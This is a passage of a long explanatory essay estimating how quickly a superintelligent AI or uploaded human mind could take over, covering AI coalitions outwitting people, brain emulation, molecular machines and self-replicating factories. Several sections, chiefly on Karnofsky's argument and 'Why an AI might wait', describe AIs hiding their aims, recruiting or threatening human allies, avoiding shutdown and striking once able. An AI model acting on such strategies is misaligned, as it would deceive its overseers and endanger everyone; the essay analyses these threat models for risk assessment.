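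Secrecy matters more if followers depend on what the leaders release. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. According to 佘, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 cut the open models' lag from over a year to about four months. Chinese AI then had two quiet months, which some people took as proof that tighter American defences against distillation had worked, but 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro arrived despite them. Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own design changes, and nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributed. If it contributed a lot, a leader that stopped selling access to its best model would pull ahead while its rivals lost their best source of training material.

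A company that did this would give up a great deal of the revenue it needs to buy chips. But it could afford a pause of a few months, which might be enough if its research had become ten times as fast.

### Several AIs acting together

Competition between developers protects people only if their AIs also compete. Hanson was comfortable with a future in which many AIs, with all sorts of motives, did most of the work in the economy. He expected human property to stay safe because the AIs would rely on the same legal system to protect themselves, and an AI that helped rob humans would weaken the rules that kept other AIs from robbing it. He wrote that economists understand well enough how completely selfish creatures can cooperate.

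Yudkowsky thought this was the problem, because AIs would be better at such cooperation than people. People can't read each other's minds, and have too little attention to check on everyone they deal with. In the 2008 debate he argued that an AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers. He thought a group of such AIs would have "no trouble coordinating" to write humans out of the law, so he feared even a takeoff in which no single system led. Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled the point.

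Today's AIs cannot yet verify each other's intentions through this kind of inspection, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that even its developers only partly understand. Vastly superhuman systems might be able to. Copies of a single model may not need to inspect each other, since they start with the same goals, and one company can run millions of them. A coalition of AIs from different developers would find it harder to keep a plot secret, because any member could gain by warning people.

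## Judging the case in which an uploaded human comes first

The mind that leaves everyone else behind could also be a copy of a person. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described such a takeover in roughly these steps:

1. Somebody creates an upload before anyone has built human-level AI.
2. Engineers, or the upload itself, make it smarter by running it faster, giving it more hardware or streamlining its design.
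3. Past a certain point, the upload can find further improvements alone, and recursive self-improvement begins.
4. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhuman while everyone else stays at about the human level.
5. Its intelligence brings it power, for example through new technologies.
6. If it wants to keep other people from uploading, it may be able to.

Bostrom classed the transcending upload as a "shriek", a future in which greater-than-human minds arise but achieve only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable, because the future would follow one egoist's wishes. He used "bang" for a sudden disaster that wipes out Earth's intelligent life. One of his AI examples is a bang. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

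The upload could destroy everyone else only if it wanted them dead and had weapons that could reach them wherever they were. Keeping others from uploading would be much easier. As long as only a few laboratories can scan a brain, the upload would only need to close those.

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) argued that self-interest would restrain whoever led in uploading, as it usually restrains the rich and powerful. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that rulers spare people partly because they can trade with them or tax them, and that these reasons disappear once a person's work is worth less than the cost of keeping that person alive. Even so, he expected most such rulers to disarm everyone else first, and to kill only as needed to stop rivals from getting the same technology.

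An AI might kill everyone out of indifference, like the AI with the mathematical problem. But an upload starts with the affections and scruples of the person it came from, and very few people want everyone else dead. The extreme scenario therefore requires an unusual person, or an upload that loses its scruples while changing itself.

### A year in under nine hours

An upload's most obvious advantage is speed. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through a year (8,766 hours) in about 8.8 hours.

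| Speed compared with a human | Calendar time for one subjective year | Subjective time in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 120 years | 6 hours |
| 5× | 73 days | 5 months |
| 1,000× | 8.8 hours | 82 years |
| 1,000,000× | 32 seconds | 82,000 years |

A fast upload would still have to wait for the rest of the world. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) points out that computers would seem sluggish to it and the Earth would feel bigger, because messages would seem to take longer. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload would wait almost three subjective years for the result of a one-day chemistry experiment. Speed would therefore help it much more with mathematics and programming than with building anything.

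The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one upload would also need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common AI chip, mainly to hold in memory the state of the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. On such a machine, the upload could run at up to about five times human speed. The computer has to update the neurons for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any of them starts the next. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds, of which the calculations for the neurons take about 11. At ten times, the whole step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, which is less than those calculations take.

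At 1,000 times human speed, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. An upload that fast would need a very different kind of computer or a much simpler model of the brain. The memo cites an estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, several hundred times fewer than the memo's own figure for a detailed simulation. But a simpler program could match a brain's abilities without preserving anyone's memories or character.

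### Copies and untested edits

Copying may matter more than speed. Raising and training an engineer takes decades, whereas a copy of an uploaded engineer could start work immediately. In 1994, Hanson predicted that uploads would multiply as fast as factories could build their hardware and people could arrange the loans. He thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every kind of job.

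Today's chips could not run that many uploads. The 2026 memo puts the world's stock of AI computing power at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If each upload needed 20,000 H100-equivalents, the whole stock could run 2,000 uploads, whereas Chan and colleagues estimated that a single company could run 20 million AI researchers. At five times human speed, the 2,000 uploads would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year, about as much as a large research organisation.

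The third advantage is that an upload's mind is a file, which its owner can edit, but it is difficult to know what to change. Hanson compared uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Similarly, scientists who understood a brain's smallest parts could copy it even if they had no idea how the whole produces intelligence. The resulting upload could look at every synapse in its own brain and still not know which ones to change to become a better scientist.

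The upload could use trial and error instead. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes making thousands or millions of copies, giving them different kinds of training or the software equivalent of drugs and brain surgery, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Shulman expected most changes to the brain itself to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, though a few might help. If it took a subjective year to tell whether a change had made a copy better at research, an upload could complete five rounds in a calendar year at five times human speed, or a thousand at 1,000 times. The short generation times that a hard takeoff needs would therefore depend on speeds that present hardware can't provide.

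Changes to the brain could also accidentally damage the upload's character. Genes, drugs, hormones and lack of sleep affect how people learn and feel, through chemistry inside the neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that an upload with slightly wrong rules for this chemistry might resemble the original person after long-term drug use. Hanson suggested that uploads might go mad or stop being able to learn after a few hundred or thousand subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, 300 subjective years take less than four months. The upload could go back to an earlier backup, but it would lose everything it had learned since. Such damage could make a decent person dangerous, but a badly damaged mind would also be less able to conquer anything.

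### Would the first team get away?

In 2008, Hanson expected uploading to begin as an expensive commercial race. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail. When one finally produced a sane, cooperative upload, the news would attract enormous investment to its rivals, and he doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then work on making uploads cheaper, and some project would start selling them as soon as they cost less than the wages of the people they replaced. Laws, customers and workplaces would take months or years to adjust.

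Shulman answered on the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* with a small model. Let *s* be the research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s).

The more research the team has done, the more researchers each computer can run. This is the growth equation in another form, with the addition of a possible sudden jump in the number of researchers. When an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one, the project may have only a few thousand human staff. A government could then give it a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run millions of emulated researchers.

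In Shulman's equation, extra hardware speeds up progress without changing the shape of the curve, so with ten times the hardware, every gain arrives in a tenth of the time. Progress could still slow later if *e* rose too little with each year of research, but a very fast start might be enough for a takeover anyway.

The model also starts when an upload costs less than a person, which looks distant. The 2026 memo puts the cost at about $40,000 an hour. Even if the upload runs at five times human speed, that is $8,000 for each hour of human work, 40 times what the memo assumes a senior professional costs. Hanson thought the first emulation would be needlessly detailed, and that engineers could easily cut its cost by several orders of magnitude by simplifying it. Yudkowsky doubted that they could do this without understanding how the brain works, and added that if they understood it that well,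 they could also upgrade the uploads. If he is right, cheap uploads and self-improving uploads would arrive at about the same time, so the scenario would begin later but be more dangerous once it did.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a lead would grow. Yudkowsky said that the leader would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would keep growing. Hanson replied that a company pays for its own uploads too. If it could rent one out for $100 an hour, using it for research costs $100 an hour in lost income, even if the electricity costs $10. Rivals could rent the same upload at the same price. Hanson's argument holds only if the leader is willing to rent to its rivals. Shulman thought that a leader who understood the stakes would keep the uploads to itself for a while, or that its government would take over the project.

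### Armies of one person

A single upload could hardly fight the whole world, so the scenario depends on whether its copies would stay loyal to each other. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of copies willing to die for their common aims. Its managers could test one upload exhaustively, save it, and staff an army, a police force and a civil service with copies. After each copy had worked for a short time, they would delete it and replace it with a fresh one from the same file, so that no copy had time to develop different loyalties.

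He thought that such a group might be much readier to go to war. Suppose that a first strike would destroy the enemy, but that the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restore its lost members from files on new hardware, so it would see the loss as similar to the deletions that happen every day. But with 20,000 chips per member, a superorganism that lost 90% of its data centres in a nuclear war would have to wait for factories to make new chips, and the war might have destroyed the factories too.

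Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values take effort to maintain and aren't enough for good coordination. Families and firms share many values, while nations share far fewer. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and nobody may know how to merge them back into one mind. If their managers keep resetting them, the copies stay loyal but forget what they have learned. He thought that contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits at less cost, and that uploads would probably form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but none that spanned the world.

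Hanson's point about forgetting is a particular problem for the transcending upload, because it has to learn a great deal very quickly. Soldiers and guards can work from a fixed file, but researchers need to retain what they learn. The upload might keep a small group of researchers that learn and a large force of guards that don't, but then it would have to trust the researchers, and even a copy of itself made a month earlier might be its most capable rival.

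### How close uploading is

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a successful emulation as a program that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes. They call a program that only matches the outputs a simulation. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate that person's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

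To build an uploaded mind, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its neurons at work, and a computer model that combines the two. They have made the most progress on the maps. The table shows where the work stood at about the start of 2026, using neuron counts from the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | How many times more a human has | Wiring map |
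|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 290 million | Complete, first in 1986 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 860,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 610,000 | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 | About 1 mm³ out of more than 400, checking unfinished |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | About 1 mm³ out of 1.2 million |

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, at which a human brain would still cost $86 billion. Much of the expense comes from people checking how software has traced each neuron, which can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), describes a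 new Google tool that cuts this work by a factor of about 80, so the price may keep falling quickly.

Recording neural activity is much further behind. Even in the roundworm, the best recordings cover only about half of its 300 neurons, and only while the worm can't move. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded every individual signal from more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. Without such data, modellers have to guess how strongly each neuron reacts.

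Working brain models still lack much of what an uploaded human would need. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model with the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When they fed it simulated sugar signals, its activity matched that of real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate. In the same year, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 chips. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation did not reproduce anyone's mind. They also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the usual number of synapses, and the simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed.

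Schons thinks that a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years for around $100 million. If that works, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, so a large investment could change these dates.

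Even the human emulation in Schons's forecast would not be an upload in Bostrom's sense. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first emulation would be a generic human brain with no particular person's memories. Most present models also keep their synapses fixed. According to the 2026 memo, such an emulation should behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, because it can't form new memories. The transcending upload has to study, invent things and redesign itself, so it needs the slow changes in synapses that happen over hours and days. Researchers understand those changes least, because the methods that produce clear images of synapses destroy the brain, so nobody can watch the same synapse change.

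### If AI arrives first

Bostrom's first step, an upload before human-level AI, now looks unlikely. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is late compared with other current forecasts but still earlier than Schons's optimistic date for emulating a generic human brain.

A powerful AI could speed up uploading, but it could not make the biology instantaneous. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* breaks the remaining work into stages:

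- **Learning the rules by which neurons change:** 3 to 12 months, since each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature.
- **Scanning and testing at least one mouse brain:** 2 to 4 months.
- **Scanning a human brain:** 2 to 4 months, with a very large number of microscopes.

If simulations replaced most of the experiments and everything worked the first time, the total time might be about six months. According to the memo, more than a year is realistic. It argues that even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan, because any method has to extract petabytes of detail from the whole volume of the brain. This is the weakest part of its argument, since it rests on the methods people know today.

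An upload made this way would start behind the AI that helped make it. It could take the lead only if people held AI back, or if somebody already controlled the AI and used it to upload and improve themselves. But a person who controlled a vastly superhuman AI would not need to be an upload to take over the world.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom discussed whether people should want uploads to come before AI. People might understand an upload better than an artificial mind, it might keep human motives, and the transition might be slower. But brain research could also help engineers build AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anybody's values, and he thought this kind might be especially unsafe. AI would still arrive later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work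 with Shulman, Salamon likewise said that emulation is not a stable resting point, though it might help people build safe AI.

Invented numbers show how close this comparison could be. Suppose that the arrival of AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that having uploads first would lower this to 20%. If the arrival of uploads carries a 10% risk of its own, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, slightly better than AI alone. If it carries 15%, the total is 32%, which is worse. Nobody can estimate these risks to within five percentage points. The 2026 memo gives a more practical reason for scepticism. It argues that trusted uploads could help only if the world stopped developing AI for long enough to create them, and that there is no clear reason to trust an upload in such strange circumstances more than a well-tested AI.

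### How long it would take to upload everyone

If "before humans are uploaded" means before *anyone else* is uploaded, the leader has only until the runner-up succeeds, which is about a year by Hanson's estimate. That year would give the leader 1,000 subjective years to stop the runner-up if it ran at 1,000 times human speed, but five if it ran at five times human speed.

If the phrase means before *everyone* is uploaded, the deadline is much later, because after the first successful upload people would still need enough microscopes to scan about eight billion brains and enough computers to run them.

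By the memo's estimate, scanning one brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, even with faster optics than anyone has yet combined with the necessary chemistry. Scanning everyone within ten years would require about 13 trillion microscopes, or 1,600 for every person alive. At $50,000 each, they would cost more than five thousand times the world's annual output. Better methods and automated factories would shrink these numbers. Starting with enough equipment to scan one brain a year, the world would need about 33 years to scan everyone if capacity doubled every year, or about three years if it doubled every month.

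Running eight billion uploads at 20,000 chips each would take 160 trillion chips, four million times the present stock. That is 22 doublings, or 22 years if the stock doubles every year. Electricity would run short sooner. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so one upload would need about 14 megawatts. Eight billion would need power equal to about two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Mass uploading therefore has to wait for computers or brain models thousands of times more efficient.

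People could store the scans and run them later. A scan of a brain's wiring takes up about two petabytes. Storing it for a month would cost around $40,000 at current cloud prices, about as much as running the upload for one hour. Storage might get cheap enough for everyone long before anyone could run the uploads. But scanning destroys the brain, so anyone who chose this would be dead until somebody ran their scan.

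A hostile AI or upload would therefore hardly need a hard takeoff to strike before everyone had uploaded. A ten-year takeoff would probably be fast enough, unless people first gained factories that multiplied very quickly. Those factories would be just as useful to the attacker.

### Would uploads be any safer?

An upload has some protections besides backups. Biological viruses can't hurt it, it doesn't need food or air, and it can travel as data. A fast upload would also have more time to think during an attack. At five times human speed, a one-day emergency would last five subjective days. This could shorten the response time if the right people had uploaded, though an AI might think much faster than they do.

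An upload depends on a data centre and a power supply large enough for a small town. A few thousand uploads might fit into dozens of buildings, while eight billion people live almost everywhere on land, and many would survive a long power cut. An attacker could also reach the uploads through the network. Hanson worried that even in a world with no superintelligence, thieves could steal one copy of an upload, make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He suggested that uploads might want physical skulls that destroyed their contents when anybody broke in.

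A backup stored where the attacker can't reach it, perhaps far from Earth, can bring a person back only if someone friendly still has the hardware to run it. A backup also exposes a person to a risk beyond death, because if the attacker got the file, the upload could suffer for as long as the attacker kept it running.

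## Estimating the time from superior intelligence to physical power on Earth

The second duration, T₂, is the time from when an AI becomes vastly superhuman to when it has enough physical power to defeat all opposition on Earth. Faster thinking shortens only the parts of T₂ that are spent thinking. It does not make cells grow, concrete set or ships cross oceans any faster.

Suppose a new technology needs a hundred rounds of laboratory work, each a week long, and each round depends on the results of the last. It will take almost two years even if an AI analyses every result instantly. Extra laboratories let the AI try more things in each round, but they don't make a round shorter. Greater intelligence could help much more, because a better designer might need only ten rounds, or think of a test that takes an hour. Much of the disagreement about T₂ is over how far intelligence can cut the number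 and length of these rounds, and nobody has data on that for minds far smarter than people.

### The dispute over molecular machines

Yudkowsky thinks intelligence could remove most of the delay. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares hold that a superintelligence would find fast ways to gain physical power that people have not thought of. His best-known example is a microscopic machine made of diamond-like material that runs on sunlight, takes its raw materials from the air and copies itself. He presents it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

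*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, traces the history of attempts to build such a thing. The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose leading figures were the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. It began in the early 2000s and aimed to build a factory that assembles products, including copies of itself, molecule by molecule. It planned to have the basic methods working by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030.

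The work never got past the first step. A tool this small can't grip atoms, so it has to bond chemically with the ones it carries and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each brick and then ripping the hand away. In one set of simulations, a germanium-tipped tool left its two carbon atoms on a diamond surface in only one attempt out of five. In later simulations, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

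Only one team, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, did experiments. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of the diamond's surface, then moved to silicon, where it managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. In 2023, titotal could find hardly any mention of the diamond research after 2013, and guessed that at the current rate nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

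Even a working nanofactory would depend on human industry. The desktop machine proposed in Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* needs electricity, cooling and simple chemicals such as natural gas. A machine operating in the wild would have to obtain all of these itself. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* adds that a machine made largely of a rare material would have trouble finding more of it, much as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

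None of this settles what a superintelligence could do. Kokotajlo, replying to titotal, agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce such machines within our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He put the chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at about 5%. titotal agreed that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is almost certainly possible, but guessed that even a million superintelligences would not build one in that time.

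titotal and Kokotajlo differed most over how long it would take to automate a laboratory fully, so that an AI wouldn't have to wait for human technicians. titotal thought it would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most, if the AIs had an obedient nation to help them. titotal replied that somebody in that nation would surely tip off the rest of the world. Both admitted that their numbers were guesses. Even Kokotajlo expected it to take much longer than Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, which allowed at most a couple of weeks for the laboratory work.

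Readers of the LessWrong copy of the post, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, argued about how much such difficulties should count. One compared Yudkowsky to somebody who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. If an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, this reader argued, the ship may still sink, but the warning should carry less weight. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage and that exploding boilers were only an example.

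There may well be a route from superior intelligence to physical power that nobody has described, but without a description, no one can tell whether it would take a week or ten years.

### Fifty doublings

Once a machine can copy itself from materials around it, the time to make a given amount depends on two numbers:

number of doublings = log₂(final mass ÷ starting mass)

total time = number of doublings × doubling time

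The classic worst case is "gray goo", in which tiny machines turn living things into more machines. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) puts the mass of all living matter on Earth at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Roughly 23% of that is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon-based machines. Growing from one kilogram to that mass takes log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50 doublings. Matching the whole mass of living matter would take 52, so the total time depends far more on the doubling time than on the exact mass.

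| Doubling time | From 1 kg (50 doublings) | From 1,000 tonnes (30 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 days | 30 hours |
| One month | 4 years | 2½ years |
| One year | 50 years | 30 years |

The machines have reached only about a thousandth of their final mass when ten doublings remain. People who first notice them at that point have ten months left if the machines double every month, or ten hours if they double every hour.

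No living thing keeps up its best doubling time for long. According to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), the fastest bacteria could copy themselves in about 500 seconds. At that pace, the descendants of a single bacterium would outweigh the Earth in less than a day, but they would run out of food long before then. In extreme environments, bacteria take on the order of a thousand years to double, almost a hundred million times as long. Freitas calculated that a minimal machine might copy itself in 100 seconds and, in theory, convert all living matter in about two hours. But he found that a shortage of sulphur alone could make the designs of the time up to 41 times slower.

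### How waste heat limits the speed

Freitas considered heat a tighter limit than materials. He assumed that making a kilogram of machine releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. If the machines multiply too quickly, the Earth can't radiate this heat into space fast enough, and its surface warms. The last doubling releases the most heat because it produces half of all the machines. The table gives his shortest times for that doubling, rounded, and includes an imaginary super-efficient machine for comparison.

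| Warming of the Earth's surface | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas thought climate scientists would immediately notice a warming of about 4°C, and concluded that machines staying below that threshold would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter, so scientists would detect them sooner. He knew of no design that came anywhere near 0.1 MJ/kg.

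Heat limits the machines' growth early. In his example, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds at first and must not warm the Earth by more than 19°C. To stay within that limit, they have to slow down once their total mass reaches 0.001% of the mass of all living matter. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months.

These times are rough estimates. The conversion could be several times faster even on Freitas's own assumptions, because he applied the 100 MJ to every kilogram of living matter, although the finished machines would weigh less than a quarter as much.

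Within weeks, McCluskey (2000) raised a more serious objection in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, pointing out that a machine can kill a living thing without converting it. If the machines used only a tenth of what they destroyed and left the rest for later, the destruction might spread about ten times as fast while producing the same heat. McCluskey also doubted that detection was the hard part, since people often notice wildfires, epidemics and invasions early and still fail to stop them.

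Heat may also hinder the defence more than the attack. In a message quoted in *Homework, was Re* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that attacking machines can give off any amount of heat, while defending a leaf is futile if the defence sets it on fire. The person replying thought it was much too early for definite heat calculations. Freitas's limit is therefore a good reason to doubt that anything could turn the whole living world into machines within days, but a much weaker reason to think that killing people would take as long.

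### Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Ordinary robots and factories already exist, so it is easier to estimate how fast their numbers could grow. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's supply of precision gears would also limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year until suppliers expanded.

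Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to surge, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They assume that humans run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots. A superintelligence might do better, but it would start with the same factories. For comparison, the United States took four years to build a government-funded synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War.

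In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks what would happen if robots could do all the physical work. He uses the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If the economy could build its own workers, it could put almost all its output into more factories, power plants and robots. Binder finds that it could then double its output about once a year using existing methods. Forethought, which interviewed him for its podcast, says this result holds even under heavy regulation.

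Binder expects the first doubling of total output to be slower, taking several years, because few suitable robots exist and the machine tools for making more are also scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

In a more technical essay, *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder works out how fast the energy supply could grow if engineers designed it for speed. The limit depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If the payback time is P and all the energy goes into building more power sources, the supply can't double in less than about 0.69 × P.

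Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder imagines panels of thin plastic film that last only a year. With batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, these would need about ten days to do the same, so the shortest doubling time is about a week. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises it to 13 days, and construction and supply delays raise it to 16. Across his designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even with slow transport. Robots and computer chips might take longer, because they have much longer supply chains. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if molecular machines could do everything locally.

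Forethought's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* discusses this kind of growth. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides it into three phases: people do the physical work under AI direction, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. It also discusses the case for weekly doubling times. Those would come late in the process, after years in which the AI depended on human workers and human-built factories.

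A country or company could become dangerous before finishing the process. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead brings four times the production. If output doubled every month, a six-month lead would bring 64 times the production. An automated arms industry also needs few workers or soldiers.

### Power through computers, money and people

An AI might not need to build much. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

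His numbers come from the difference between how much computation it takes to train an AI and how much it takes to run one. If training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The AI's owner could use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their number might soon reach billions.

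People could try to stop the AIs by switching their computers off. Karnofsky expects the AIs to prepare for this by finding human allies, whom they might pay, threaten or promise good treatment later. The allies could legally buy property and rent computers for them. Or the AIs might take over a company's computers while appearing to still do their jobs. Either way, they could build up a base until attacking it became too dangerous or difficult.

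The hacking part of Karnofsky's argument has become more plausible since he wrote it. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. But Karnofsky doesn't estimate how long any step would take. Money can move in seconds, whereas winning over officials or soldiers may take months, and each new ally might report the plan. If the AIs then had to make their own military equipment, they would face the same delays as any other manufacturer, unless people had already put them in charge of enough robots and weapons.

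| Route | Slowest step | Likely time for that step |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines | Laboratory work before the first machine can copy itself | Unknown; a few years is an optimistic guess |
| Robots and factories | The first doublings, using today's factories | Several years |
| Existing computers, money and people | Gaining allies, safe sites and equipment without being stopped | Unknown; shorter if AIs already run much of the economy and the armed forces |

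An AI could combine these routes, for example by earning money to pay for laboratories.

### Why an AI might wait

Killing everyone, disempowering everyone and controlling industry are different things, and an AI could do one without the others. If it killed most people while the machines it depended on still needed human workers, power stations would stop and nobody would replace broken chips. Or it might take control of governments and armies but keep people alive to run the mines and factories. This would count as defeat in Karnofsky's sense, but not as the extreme scenario, in which everyone dies.

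An AI that wants to survive therefore has a practical reason not to kill people until it can replace them. The world has about 5 billion people of working age. If factories had already made 10 million humanoid robots and each did the work of one person, the number of robots would have to double about nine times to replace everyone, which would take roughly nine years at one doubling a year. But most people work to meet the needs of other people, which the AI could ignore. If it needed only 1% of the workforce, 50 million robots would be enough, which would take between two and three doublings. Nobody knows the right percentage, and making advanced chips without people might be harder than making the robots.

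Molecular machines matter so much to the extreme scenario because they could end an AI's dependence on human industry in a single step. A machine that took its energy and materials from its surroundings would need no miners, power stations or shipping. Without such machines, an AI would have to build an independent industry before attacking, unless it cared too little about its own survival to wait.

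AIs could seem harmless while they gain physical power. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work to make AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Like the population of a country before a revolution, the AIs would mostly behave well until they could win, and only then attack. T₂ might then last for years, but people would have only the part of it after the first clear warning to respond.

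Waiting also has risks for the AI. Its developers might retrain or replace it, or a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage first. One reader of titotal's post suggested that if several AIs were waiting, they might race each other to take over, and some would make attempts unlikely to succeed. A failed attempt could give people a warning that they would not get from a more patient AI.

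## Estimating the time to reach and destroy the rest of the solar system

Destroying the solar system can mean killing everyone in it or taking its planets apart. The extreme scenario requires only the killing, as does the definition of failure in Yudkowsky's plan from 2000. The third duration, T₃, is the time from control of the Earth to the destruction of all intelligent life elsewhere, so it depends on where people live rather than on an attacker's ability to take planets apart.

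In December 2026, the only people not living on Earth are the crews of the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station, usually about ten altogether. They orbit about 400 km up and rely on regular deliveries of food and spare parts. If everyone on the ground died, they could hold out for some months or come home. The United States and China both aim to land people on the Moon by about 2030, but those crews would also live on supplies from Earth, so they wouldn't be a settlement.

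A settlement that could outlive the Earth would need its own industry. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes factories on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt that turn local material into more machinery. Astronauts would guide them, and a young colony might still need expensive equipment from Earth. According to the paper, a fully independent robotic factory was beyond the technology of the time. If the Earth were destroyed, a Mars base that still relied on its equipment would survive for a while and then fail.

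### How much energy it takes to pull a planet apart

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI "consuming and transforming the solar system over the course of a few days". This was an aside in an argument about economic growth, and he gave no calculation, but the timescale can be roughly checked using physics.

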